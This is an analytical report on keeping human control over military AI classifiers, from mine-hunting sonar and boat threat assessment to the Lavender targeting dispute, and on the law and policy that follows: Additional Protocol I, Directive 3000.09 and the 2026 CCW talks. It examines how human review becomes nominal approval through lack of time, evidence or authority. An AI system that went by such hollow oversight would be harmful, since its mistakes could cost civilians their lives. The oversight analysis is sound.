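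Between trials, a rising agreement rate is a reason to look more closely. If an operator who used to agree with 80 percent of classifications now agrees with 99 percent, the classifier may have improved or the operator may have stopped checking. The log can help show which, because it records how long the operator spent on each contact and whether they opened the second view. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to verify results themselves.

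Software updates call for an extra trial. An operator who has learned over months that the classifier fails among boulders may keep rejecting its answers there after engineers have fixed the fault, and may keep trusting it on sand, where the new version is worse. If updates arrive every few days, a full trial for each would be impractical. The navy could instead send a short note on what changed, with a dozen contacts on which the old and new versions disagree, and save the full trial for larger changes.

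## Giving the operator the means to contest a classification

An operator who spots a mistake also needs to be able to act on it. Suppose the classifier labels the half-buried object mine-like and the operator thinks it is an oil drum. To contest the label, the operator needs evidence the classifier didn't use, time to examine it, authority to refuse or delay the next step, and a procedure by which a refusal changes what happens. A navy can run an approval step that lacks any one of these:

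| What is missing | How approval can still take place |
|---|---|
| New evidence | The operator sees only the image that the classifier has already scored |
| Time | The next contact appears after 30 seconds, whether or not the operator has finished |
| Authority | Standing orders send a diver to everything above 0.8, so the operator only confirms the order |
| A route to the outcome | The operator can mark a contact "disputed", but nobody reads the mark before the dive |

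In all four cases the log shows a name and an approval, so an investigator who read only the log would think that a person had been in control.

Witnesses made a similar point to members of the US Congress on 16 September 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and three research or policy institutes. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. An approval button is little evidence of control if the reviewer lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Because this was testimony rather than measurement, it doesn't show how often reviewers are in that position.

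### Evidence the classifier did not use

The operator may know that local crews sink lobster pots along a certain ledge. The classifier lacks this evidence because it works only from the image. Looking longer at the same image is less useful, because the shadow that caused the classifier's error may also mislead the operator.

Several sources can agree and still be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos describes commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos had the authority to refuse, but nothing in the reports gave him a reason to. He thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome,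 so a machine can sometimes give people the grounds they need to object.

A bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The requirement addresses the right problem, but a non-AI source may not be independent. An analyst who looks at the same sonar image the classifier used adds little new evidence, while a camera image of the object would be new evidence even if software sorted it.

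### Resolving a disputed contact

When a mine-hunting operator disputes a flag, the system should prevent anyone from deleting the contact or marking the spot safe until someone has resolved the dispute. The operator also notes a reason, such as "flat rock, seen only from the north".

The operator's reason for contesting a classification helps the crew decide where to send the vehicle next. If one face of a rock may be casting a misleading shadow, a pass from another direction could show a different shape. If the operator suspects an oil drum, which can resemble a mine from every side, the crew should inspect it with a camera next. In our channel, another sonar pass can move a contact down the queue but can't close it.

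A camera on a robotic craft keeps people away from the object, but it shows only what is above the sand and is of little use in murky water. A diver may learn more, but at greater risk. Either way, the crew should record one of four results: mine, not a mine, could not tell, or not found. An object recorded as "not found" may still be a mine, because sand may have covered it or the craft may have gone to the wrong spot.

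The record should also include the score, the software version, the images, the operator's first opinion and the date. The date matters because an enemy can mine a cleared lane again. Stephen N R reports that on 30 August 2026 US forces struck rocket launchers on Iran's Larak Island that, according to the US military, were about to fire mines into the Strait of Hormuz. The crew also cannot close a contact just because ships have passed over it safely. Some mines detonate only after a certain number of ships have gone by, according to Down To Earth.

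The crew can correct its chart at once, but correcting the classifier takes longer. Finding one oil drum doesn't justify retraining it, and a single wrong entry by a diver could make it worse. Developers need many such findings and should keep some out of the training data to test the new version. Project AMMO, the US Navy contract that Defense News reported, is meant to cut the time needed to update the classifier to days.

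Operators also need a way to flag a contact that the classifier left unflagged. The one missed mine in our channel is among the 892 unflagged contacts, so an operator who can only reject flags cannot correct that error. The operator should be able to open any part of the sonar image, including places where the prescreener found nothing, and add a contact by hand.

All this is possible because the object stays where it is and does nothing while the crew checks. The Hormuz operation ran for four months, mostly at night. A delay keeps a shipping lane closed, which can be very expensive, but it doesn't make the mine more dangerous to the crew.

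### When the object moves or threatens

Suppose a boat approaches a warship at 15 metres a second, about 30 knots. The crew first classifies it at 5 kilometres and must decide before it comes within 2 kilometres. That leaves 200 seconds, and a three-minute check of the classification would use 180 of them. During the check, the boat may turn, which changes its appearance, and in crowded water the crew may confuse it with another boat. Waiting is also a risk because a hostile boat keeps getting closer.

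This is the basis of the argument that speed protects forces. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports May 2026 testimony by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He gave the example of a space-based interceptor that might hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it releases decoys. He argued that autonomous systems carry different levels of risk and that policy should account for those differences.

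The example is strong because hardly anyone could gather new evidence in that time, and hesitation could cost many lives. People would have to challenge the system beforehand, when they test it and limit where and when it may fire. Even Ramos, who opposes removing people from lethal decisions, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. He objects to their use in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

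The argument for less review time is much weaker when the target is not about to attack anyone. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical commander who is preparing to leave a compound for an unknown destination. A strike would be lawful but would almost certainly end secret ceasefire talks. Time is short, but waiting would lose an opportunity rather than let a missile through. Planners who want less time for review should therefore have to state what they would lose by waiting, and whether the enemy or their own schedule sets the deadline.

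### One reviewer and 120 contacts an hour

Suppose the classifier flags 120 contacts an hour and one person reviews them. If a proper check of the images and the chart takes three minutes, the reviewer can do 20 an hour, and the other 100 go unchecked. At the rate in our channel, one flag in 12 is a mine, so the 120 flags would include ten mines. Checking 20 contacts in no particular order would cover only one or two of those mines.

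A navy could deal with this in four ways:

| Remedy | What it involves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer flags | A higher threshold, leaving 20 flags an hour | Mines below the new threshold get no check |
| More reviewers | Six people working without a break, or eight who each work 50 minutes an hour | Trained staff |
| Abstention | People see only the contacts the classifier is unsure about | Confident mistakes go through |
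| Slower tempo | Six hours of review for every hour of survey | The channel stays closed for longer |

Raising the threshold can make flags more accurate while removing real mines from the list. If the 20 remaining flags included seven of the ten mines, 35 percent of the flags would be correct and the reviewer's time would be better spent, but the other three mines would no longer be listed. If the reviewer instead sorted all 120 contacts by score and checked the top 20, those checks would cover the same seven mines, and the other three would stay on the chart as unresolved.

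For mines, slowing down is often the best choice, because the contacts can wait. An eight-hour survey would produce 960 flags and 48 hours of work for one reviewer, or 16 hours each for three. For an approaching boat, only the other three remedies are available, and the navy has to arrange them in advance.

The system's default also matters when the reviewer runs out of time. Although a person supervises in both cases, a system that waits for approval holds the 100 unchecked contacts, while one that goes ahead unless someone objects acts on all 100.

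The War on the Rocks essay similarly divides 24 hours by a thousand strikes, the widely cited pace of the US campaign against Iran, and gets about 86 seconds per decision. That is the average interval between strikes, which may differ greatly from the time each reviewer had. If 20 teams had worked in parallel, each would have had nearly 29 minutes per strike. Staff may also have approved some targets days earlier. To judge the quality of the review, an investigator would need the number of reviewers and the time each one spent.

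### Sending doubtful cases to people, with a guarantee

If people can check only some contacts, the software has to choose well which ones they check. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, CARE, that makes this choice with a statistical guarantee. The user sets a tolerance, such as 5 percent, and CARE keeps the overall chance of a wrong final decision at or below it, even while the software learns from people's answers.

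For each case, an AI model gives an answer and a confidence. CARE first corrects both, using a Gaussian process to apply human answers about similar cases. It then compares the corrected confidence with a threshold based on earlier mistakes. If versions of the software trained on different parts of the human answers disagree about the case, the threshold goes up. If the corrected confidence is below the threshold, the case goes to a person.

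CARE also sends people some cases it is confident about, to learn from them, and records how likely each case was to be chosen. It uses these records to correct for the checked cases not being a random sample. A mine-hunting crew that inspects only flagged contacts also bases its figures on a non-random sample.

Zhang and colleagues tested CARE on driving, hate speech, robot safety and workplace hazards. On videos of workplace hazards, with a tolerance of 5 percent, CARE referred 21.7 percent of cases to people. A simpler method that calibrates the threshold but doesn't correct the model referred 57.1 percent. When the researchers used the model's own inflated confidence, the simpler method's share of referrals rose by 28 percentage points, while CARE's stayed about the same.

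None of the data were military, and the reference labels supplied with each dataset stood in for human reviewers. The guarantee assumes that the person is always right, that there are only two classes, and that each case comes independently from the same population. If reviewers misjudged 10 percent of the 21.7 percent of cases they received, their errors would add about 2 percentage points to the 5 percent tolerance. Contacts on one stretch of seabed are not independent, and an enemy that lays a new kind of mine changes the population.

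Like conformal prediction's guarantee, this one applies only to the average over all decisions. In our channel, where 1 percent of contacts are mines, the software could miss every mine and still stay within a 5 percent tolerance. A navy would need a separate limit on missed mines and enough verified mines to set it.

The method also does not limit referrals to the number reviewers can handle. At a referral rate of 21.7 percent, 120 contacts an hour would produce 26 three-minute checks, or 78 minutes of work. At 57.1 percent, the checks would take nearly three and a half hours. The guarantee assumes that the reviewer is always right. If a tired reviewer rushes through the excess, that assumption fails when the guarantee is most needed.

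### Heat maps and other explanations

Developers sometimes try to help reviewers with a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the classifier's score. On the half-buried object, it might highlight the shadow. If it highlighted a sand ripple beside the object instead, the operator would have good reason to doubt the label. But a highlighted shadow would look much the same for a mine and an oil drum, and the heat map contains no evidence from outside the image.

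Experiments on other kinds of images give little reason to expect that heat maps will help operators catch many errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 clinicians on written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73 percent accurate. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 points. When heat maps accompanied the biased advice, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the 2.2-point difference could be due to chance. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues found that visual explanations made people trust a classifier's predictions even when they were wrong, and didn't help people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

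Neither study involved sonar operators, who might do better because they know how to read a shadow. Heat maps may be more useful to developers, who can look through hundreds and notice that the network keeps relying on ripples. An operator with three minutes would probably learn more from a second view of the object than from a heat map.

The War on the Rocks essay proposes a more active form of help, in which a second AI system argues against each targeting recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This could prompt questions a hurried reviewer would miss. But if both systems learned from the same data, the second may have the same gaps. The essay also concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

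### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known account of approval without a real check concerns Lavender, an Israeli system reportedly used in Gaza, though it was not a sensor classifier. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, reports that the system used surveillance data about most of Gaza's residents to rate almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Abraham's sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

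One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. This check could catch very few mistakes, because any man Lavender had wrongly marked would pass it. Sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

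Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At three minutes each, the reviews would take 1,850 hours, or a week's work for about 46 people. An army could staff that, but properly examining the raw intelligence would take far longer than three minutes per person. The sources said that officers had no duty to do so.

The reported error rate of about 10 percent came from a manual check of several hundred people the system had selected. If that rate applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 were not members of the armed groups. With a sample of 300, the true rate could plausibly have been from 7 to 14 percent. One officer also said that the army lowered the rating threshold for an attack on days with too few targets. The people added this way had lower ratings and were probably misidentified more often, so the sampled rate would not apply to them.

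Some of Abraham's sources defended the practice by saying that the error rate was known and there was no time to investigate every junior militant. But an operator who knows that one person in ten is wrongly marked still needs evidence about each person to find out which ones.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account in a response to the Guardian and denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

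These accounts contradict each other about what the system was. The IDF describes the reviews its directives require, while the officers describe the reviews they carried out, so both could be partly right about those. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Logs of how long analysts spent on each target, which records they opened and how many targets they rejected would do much to settle the dispute.

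### Procedures for a 90-second decision

A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a commander with 90 seconds to authorise a strike. A partner country's model recommends the target with a confidence of 0.94, and that country's analysts have spent 16 hours studying it. The commander has met none of them. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The article argues that published Australian doctrine sets no standard for this situation, and suggests five procedures for units to try:

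| Procedure | What people do | How far it helps a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Call and response | The operator reads out the recommendation, confidence, model and data source, and the commander acknowledges each | Exposes an unknown model or source, but adds no evidence about the target |
| Bias flag | Staff tag targets that rest on suspect data or a recently updated model | Changes the paperwork and later review, but doesn't stop the strike |
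| Second pair of eyes | A second authority must approve strikes above a set level of risk | Can stop a strike, if that person has time and other evidence |
| Legal script | The legal officer asks five questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI | Asks directly for new evidence |
| After-action review | The unit records the model, confidence and checks made | Helps with later strikes |

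The article reminds commanders that they can refuse a recommendation, but none of the five procedures covers what happens to the target afterwards. A unit that tried them could add a rule that a refused target stays on hold until a named person brings new evidence. Without that rule, the same recommendation could go to another commander ten minutes later.

The legal script comes closest to a real challenge, but it allows 30 seconds for five questions, or six seconds each, which is enough time to hear a prepared answer but too short to work one out. Someone on the commander's own staff would have to make the independent check during the 16 hours before the recommendation arrives.

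## What certainty and human control the law and military policy require

The legal officer in that example has 30 seconds to advise on a target that the classifier identified with a confidence of 0.94. No rule of international law permits an attack just because the confidence is that high. The law requires attackers to check their targets and sets out what they must presume when doubt remains. Military policies also require people to keep some control over the decision. Testers could check whether a force meets some of these duties, but others only state a general aim.

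### The duty to verify and the rule for doubt

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Australia and most NATO members, including Britain, have joined it. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not, but the United States accepts parts of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

The basic duty is distinction. Attackers may aim only at combatants, at civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Three articles cover what to do when the attacker isn't sure:

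- Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not.
- Article 50 requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.
- Article 52 requires them to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not serving military action.

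The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies even when the probability is high. Britain has declared that it takes "feasible" to mean practicable given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A crew with 200 seconds therefore has to do less than a planning staff with 16 hours, but neither may skip a quick check that could change its conclusion about the target.

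The presumption about objects in Article 52 is narrower than the one about people in Article 50. When there is doubt, a fishing boat is presumed civilian because it is normally a civilian object, but a grey patrol craft with a gun mount is not. Article 50 still applies to anyone aboard the patrol craft who might be a civilian.

The Protocol's rules on attacks mainly protect civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions", which is generally considered slightly less strict than requiring all feasible ones. The San Remo Manual, an expert group's 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare, also applies the principle of distinction at sea and calls for all feasible measures to gather information before an attack.

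These rules place few limits on the mine-hunting crew. The crew may send a diver to the half-buried object because inspecting it isn't an attack. If the crew blows up an oil drum by mistake, it has wasted an explosive charge. The legal question becomes serious if the object could be part of a gas pipeline, or if the classifier is sorting boats with people aboard.

### Why no treaty gives a percentage

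The diplomats who negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s were writing for commanders who judged targets from sightings and reports, seldom from a calculated probability. The Protocol doesn't define "doubt". The word can't sensibly mean any doubt at all, because some doubt remains even at 99.9 percent certainty, so no attack would be lawful.

States have used other terms to narrow the meaning of "doubt". Britain declared on joining that the rule about persons applies only to "substantial doubt" that remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect troops. Since July 2023, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. US rules of engagement in Iraq in 2003 required "reasonable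 certainty" about a target, and a 2013 presidential policy on strikes outside active war zones required "near certainty". "Near certainty" is stricter, but two officers could assign quite different percentages to either phrase.

A minimum probability set by treaty would also be easy to evade. Staff who needed to reach it could assume a higher base rate, which raises the probability without any new sensor data, or choose the reference class with the highest share of hostile cases.

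A classifier's label may cover less than the legal question of whether a target is a military objective. Suppose a classifier accurately reports a 95 percent probability that a boat has the hull of a certain fast attack craft. If a militia uses a third of the boats with that hull and fishermen use the rest, the probability that this boat is a military objective is only about 32 percent. A legal adviser therefore has to know what the label means before comparing the reported probability with any standard.

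### One boat at 60 and at 95 percent

Suppose a small boat is heading for a warship, and the warship's crew has 200 seconds to decide how to respond. The ship's systems give a probability that the boat is hostile, calibrated and corrected for local conditions. The probability is 60 percent in one version of the case and 95 percent in the other. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about what the crew may do.

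The simplest proposal is a fixed minimum probability, for example 90 percent. Everyone knows the minimum in advance, and an investigator can check afterwards whether it was met. But the same minimum would apply to a boat that could sink the ship within a minute and to one drifting ten kilometres away.

Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that the required certainty should vary with the circumstances. A commander may accept more doubt when the target matters more militarily, and needs more certainty when a mistake would do more harm to civilians. The earlier formula for attack thresholds shows how this could work. If wrongly destroying the boat would be as bad as wrongly sparing it, the threshold is 50 percent. If it would be 20 times as bad, as assumed earlier, the threshold is 95.2 percent, and the boat, at 95 percent, falls just short.

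The variable standard explains why crews defending themselves get more latitude than planners. Its weakness is that a commander can justify a poor identification by rating the target as very important. If the suspected enemy leader in a house is valuable enough, even a 40 percent probability that the identification is correct could meet the standard, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to treat people as civilians when their status is in doubt.

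In *Law and Morality at War* (2017), the legal philosopher Adil Haque sets a more demanding threshold. He argues that killing a civilian is a much graver wrong than failing to prevent a death, so soldiers must accept some extra risk to themselves before they shoot at someone who may be a civilian. This could be expressed by counting the killing as 50 times as bad as the failure, which gives a threshold of 98 percent. Critics answer that a warship's crew may lose the ship if it waits for such certainty, and that the lives of the people aboard also deserve protection.

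The reasonable-commander standard is closest to how courts and military manuals approach the question. A decision meets this standard if a competent commander, with the information and time available, could have concluded that the boat was a lawful target.

| Standard | Boat at 60 percent | Boat at 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum of 90 percent | Hold fire | May fire |
| Varies with the stakes, both mistakes equally bad | May fire | May fire |
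| Varies with the stakes, wrongly firing 20 times as bad | Hold fire | Hold fire, by a fraction |
| Demanding moral threshold, set at 50 to 1 | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Reasonable commander | Hold fire, except perhaps in the last seconds before an apparent attack | May fire if no quick check remains |

The last row depends on the checks the crew could still make. Suppose the crew can fire a warning flare, and that 90 percent of hostile boats would keep coming, compared with 30 percent of harmless ones. If the boat at 60 percent keeps coming, the probability that it is hostile rises to 82 percent, and if it turns away, the probability falls to 18 percent. For the boat at 95 percent, the probability rises to 98.3 percent if it keeps coming, which is above even the 98 percent threshold, and falls to 73 percent if it turns away. Even at 95 percent, a crew that had time to fire the flare and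 didn't would have trouble showing that it did everything feasible.

A commander can meet the reasonable-commander standard while relying on an unsound probability from a classifier. The commander may reasonably believe a figure of 95 percent because the navy supplied the software and said it worked. If nobody tested it on small boats, the figure could be worthless even though the belief was reasonable, and someone earlier in the chain then has to answer for the lack of testing.

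A navy can combine these standards. It could set a minimum certainty in its own rules of engagement, require more where the harm would be greater, and still require the crew to use the flare. The minimum would prevent the worst use of the variable standard, and commanders could set different figures for different missions because it would be national policy rather than a treaty.

### What the US directive asks of a classifier

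The most detailed public policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers how the department designs, tests, approves and uses weapons with autonomous functions.

#### Which systems it covers

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, identify and rank potential targets, as long as the operator controls the selection.

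A "specific target group" has to be a particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, not a type of tank. If an operator tells a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley, the classifier selects the targets, so the weapon is autonomous. Just Security raises a harder case, in which a drone swarm sets out to attack one formation, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The classifier may correctly identify a tank but not whether it belonged to the formation the commander approved.

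The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it doesn't cover the classifier on an unarmed survey vehicle. Its exclusion of mines doesn't extend to the equipment that hunts them. The directive might cover a robotic craft that classifies an object and then destroys it with its own charge, if the Pentagon counts the craft as a weapon system.

Software that recommends people or places for attack may be exempt for the same reason, even though its errors can kill more people than a survey classifier's. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The department would then have to test and review the step where most of the classifying happens.

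#### Human judgment, testing and understanding

The directive's central clause requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security reports that in 2016 the US Mission to the United Nations described the wording as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the environment. The clause doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A person could satisfy it by setting the area, time and threshold before launch.

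The directive is more specific about testing. The department must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and the results must give "sufficient confidence" that it works as expected. If the weapon can't finish an engagement within the intended time and area, it must stop or get input from the operator. The directive lists decoys as a cause of failure, so a classifier tested without them would not meet the requirement.

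The directive gives no figure for "sufficient confidence". It requires the Pentagon's research chief to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so such figures may exist in internal documents. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not achieving the lowest possible risk. This leaves a programme to decide how many wrong targets are acceptable.

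The clauses on operators require an interface that trained people can readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status and clear steps for turning functions on and off. The services must certify operators' training and regularly review whether operators and commanders understand what the system can and cannot do. Relevant staff must also be able to audit and explain the technology and its data.

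None of these clauses requires the screen to show a probability. A display with the word "hostile", a green status light and an off switch could satisfy the interface clause without showing the classifier's probability of 60 percent. The clause on understanding limitations is more helpful, because an operator who takes 60 percent for certainty doesn't understand the system.

#### Senior review and its exceptions

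Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before its first operational use. At the second review, they must confirm that interfaces and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment. They must also confirm that a monitoring arrangement can detect changes in the environment, the data and the weapon's use. For a classifier, these changes could include a new seabed, a new sonar setting or a drop in the share of real targets.

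A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or environment change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Over a year, many small updates could produce a model very different from the one officials approved, without any single update being large enough to require a review. The directive partly addresses this by requiring tests after changes to confirm that they haven't weakened critical safety features.

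Several kinds of weapon, including semi-autonomous ones, need no senior review. Autonomous weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship from sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment. The Patriot batteries that shot down coalition aircraft in 2003 would probably have met those conditions, which is a reason not to assume that defensive classifiers are safer. Exempt weapons must still go through ordinary testing and legal review. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

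The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop in every case. Its definition of an autonomous weapon includes systems that attack without further input, and the review exists to approve some of them. People often misdescribe the directive. For example, a defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under it, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

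### A revision that is due

The January 2023 version of the directive was still the latest when the Congressional Research Service (2026) described the policy in March. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum (NSPM-11) ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No revision appears to have been published by late November, so readers should check whether one has since replaced the clauses described here.

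Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in June how the update to its autonomous weapons policy would prevent friendly fire, including from targeting recommendations, and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. Outsiders may find it hard to judge the answer, because the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through its reviews (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

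NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. The revised doctrine states that a human currently starts each action, and it anticipates systems in which AI starts actions and humans monitor them. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines for decisions made with AI but doesn't supply them. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

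In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's central phrase into law, requiring personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. If enacted, the requirement would survive a revision of the directive, but somebody would still have to decide what "appropriate" means for an operator with 20 seconds.

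### Britain, NATO, Australia and the Red Cross

Each of these bodies uses its own phrase for human control, and The Cove lists several of them together. Britain's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936 (2024), requires "appropriate human oversight", and wider British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles, adopted in 2021, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

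Britain's policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires the relevant people to understand AI systems "and their outputs", and requires designers to build in ways of achieving this. This is closer to a duty to explain a score of 0.9 than the American clause about system status is. A British official could reasonably check whether operators know what a score means, and reject the display if they don't.

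NATO's principles require each AI application to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout its life. Such testing matters because a classifier's results on one seabed may not hold on another. But each member country approves its own weapons, so the principles take effect only as far as national officials apply them.

In a 2019 paper to the UN expert group, Australia described its approach as a system of control with many layers, from legal review and design through training and rules of engagement to the attack itself and its evaluation. This approach recognises that people exercise control at many points before anyone sees a contact. It can also make control hard to find, because the people at each layer may assume that another layer has caught the problem. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), published by Australia's defence science agency, offers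 project teams a checklist and a risk matrix, but it isn't government policy. Article 36 of the Protocol requires Australia, like Britain, to review the legality of new weapons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, goes further than any of these governments. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects cannot be adequately predicted. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed in 2021 limiting the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, and keeping the weapons away from places where civilians are present. People would also have to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time.

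Under the Red Cross proposal, an autonomous weapon could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships. A fishing boat that a militia has borrowed is a military objective only because of how the militia is using it. A warship's crew could still fire on such a boat, but a person would have to select it, whatever the classifier's score. This rule is practical for classifiers because an image shows a boat's hull but usually not its owner's intentions. However, a swarm of such boats could arrive faster than people can select them.

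### Duties that testers can check

Testers can check whether a weapon stops at the edge of its area, whether the off switch works, whether an approval covers the current software version, and whether operators have completed their training. They can also test whether operators catch planted mistakes, which is more informative than a training certificate.

The terms "appropriate", "meaningful" and "context-appropriate" describe only an aim until someone adds details. If one unit gave reviewers 20 seconds per target and another gave them 30 minutes and a second source, both could claim to exercise appropriate judgment, and the term provides no way to test either claim. A navy that required operators to reject 80 percent of planted errors with the evidence in front of them would have a measurable standard that a crew could fail.

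The vague wording is useful because a fixed figure may not suit every situation. A three-minute review, for example, would be too long for an incoming missile and far too short for a house that staff have watched for a week. Crews may also treat a measurable rule as the whole goal, practising to pass the trial and then approving everything afterwards. It makes sense to keep the broad duty in the law and let each programme set figures for meeting it with its own weapon, as long as the programme publishes them or at least shows them to an outside reviewer.

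### The expert group's text

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapons. A group of government experts had a mandate to draft the elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. A United Nations transcript records the group's chair presenting the final report, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 after three years of work.

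The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the draft that the CCW Group of Governmental Experts took into its last year, would prohibit states from using lethal autonomous weapons to attack civilians and would have them not acquire any that cannot be used lawfully. Every use would have to comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, and the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". These provisions largely restate existing law, and none sets a level of certainty. The experts may have changed the wording before they adopted it. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the agreed text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced it.

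Türkiye's comments when the group presented its final report show that the report kept references to human judgment and control. In a second United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that these references create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Other states may read them differently. Human Rights Watch had welcomed the draft's emphasis on the role of humans in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), three days before the draft was adopted. Wording that satisfied both Türkiye and Human Rights Watch may have made consensus possible by leaving the disagreement unresolved.

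### The November conference and the case for a binding treaty

The convention's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 had already called on them to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

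The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure had forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier in the week. The parties agreed that experts would develop an instrument over the next two years and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

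Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law places duties on states and individuals but leaves unclear how those duties apply when software selects the target. They also fear that weapons are spreading faster than diplomats can work, as Brazil's ambassador complained in Geneva. The fate of Directive 3000.09 also supports their case, because it shows that one government can order a rewrite of its own policy in 90 days, which it couldn't do alone with a treaty.

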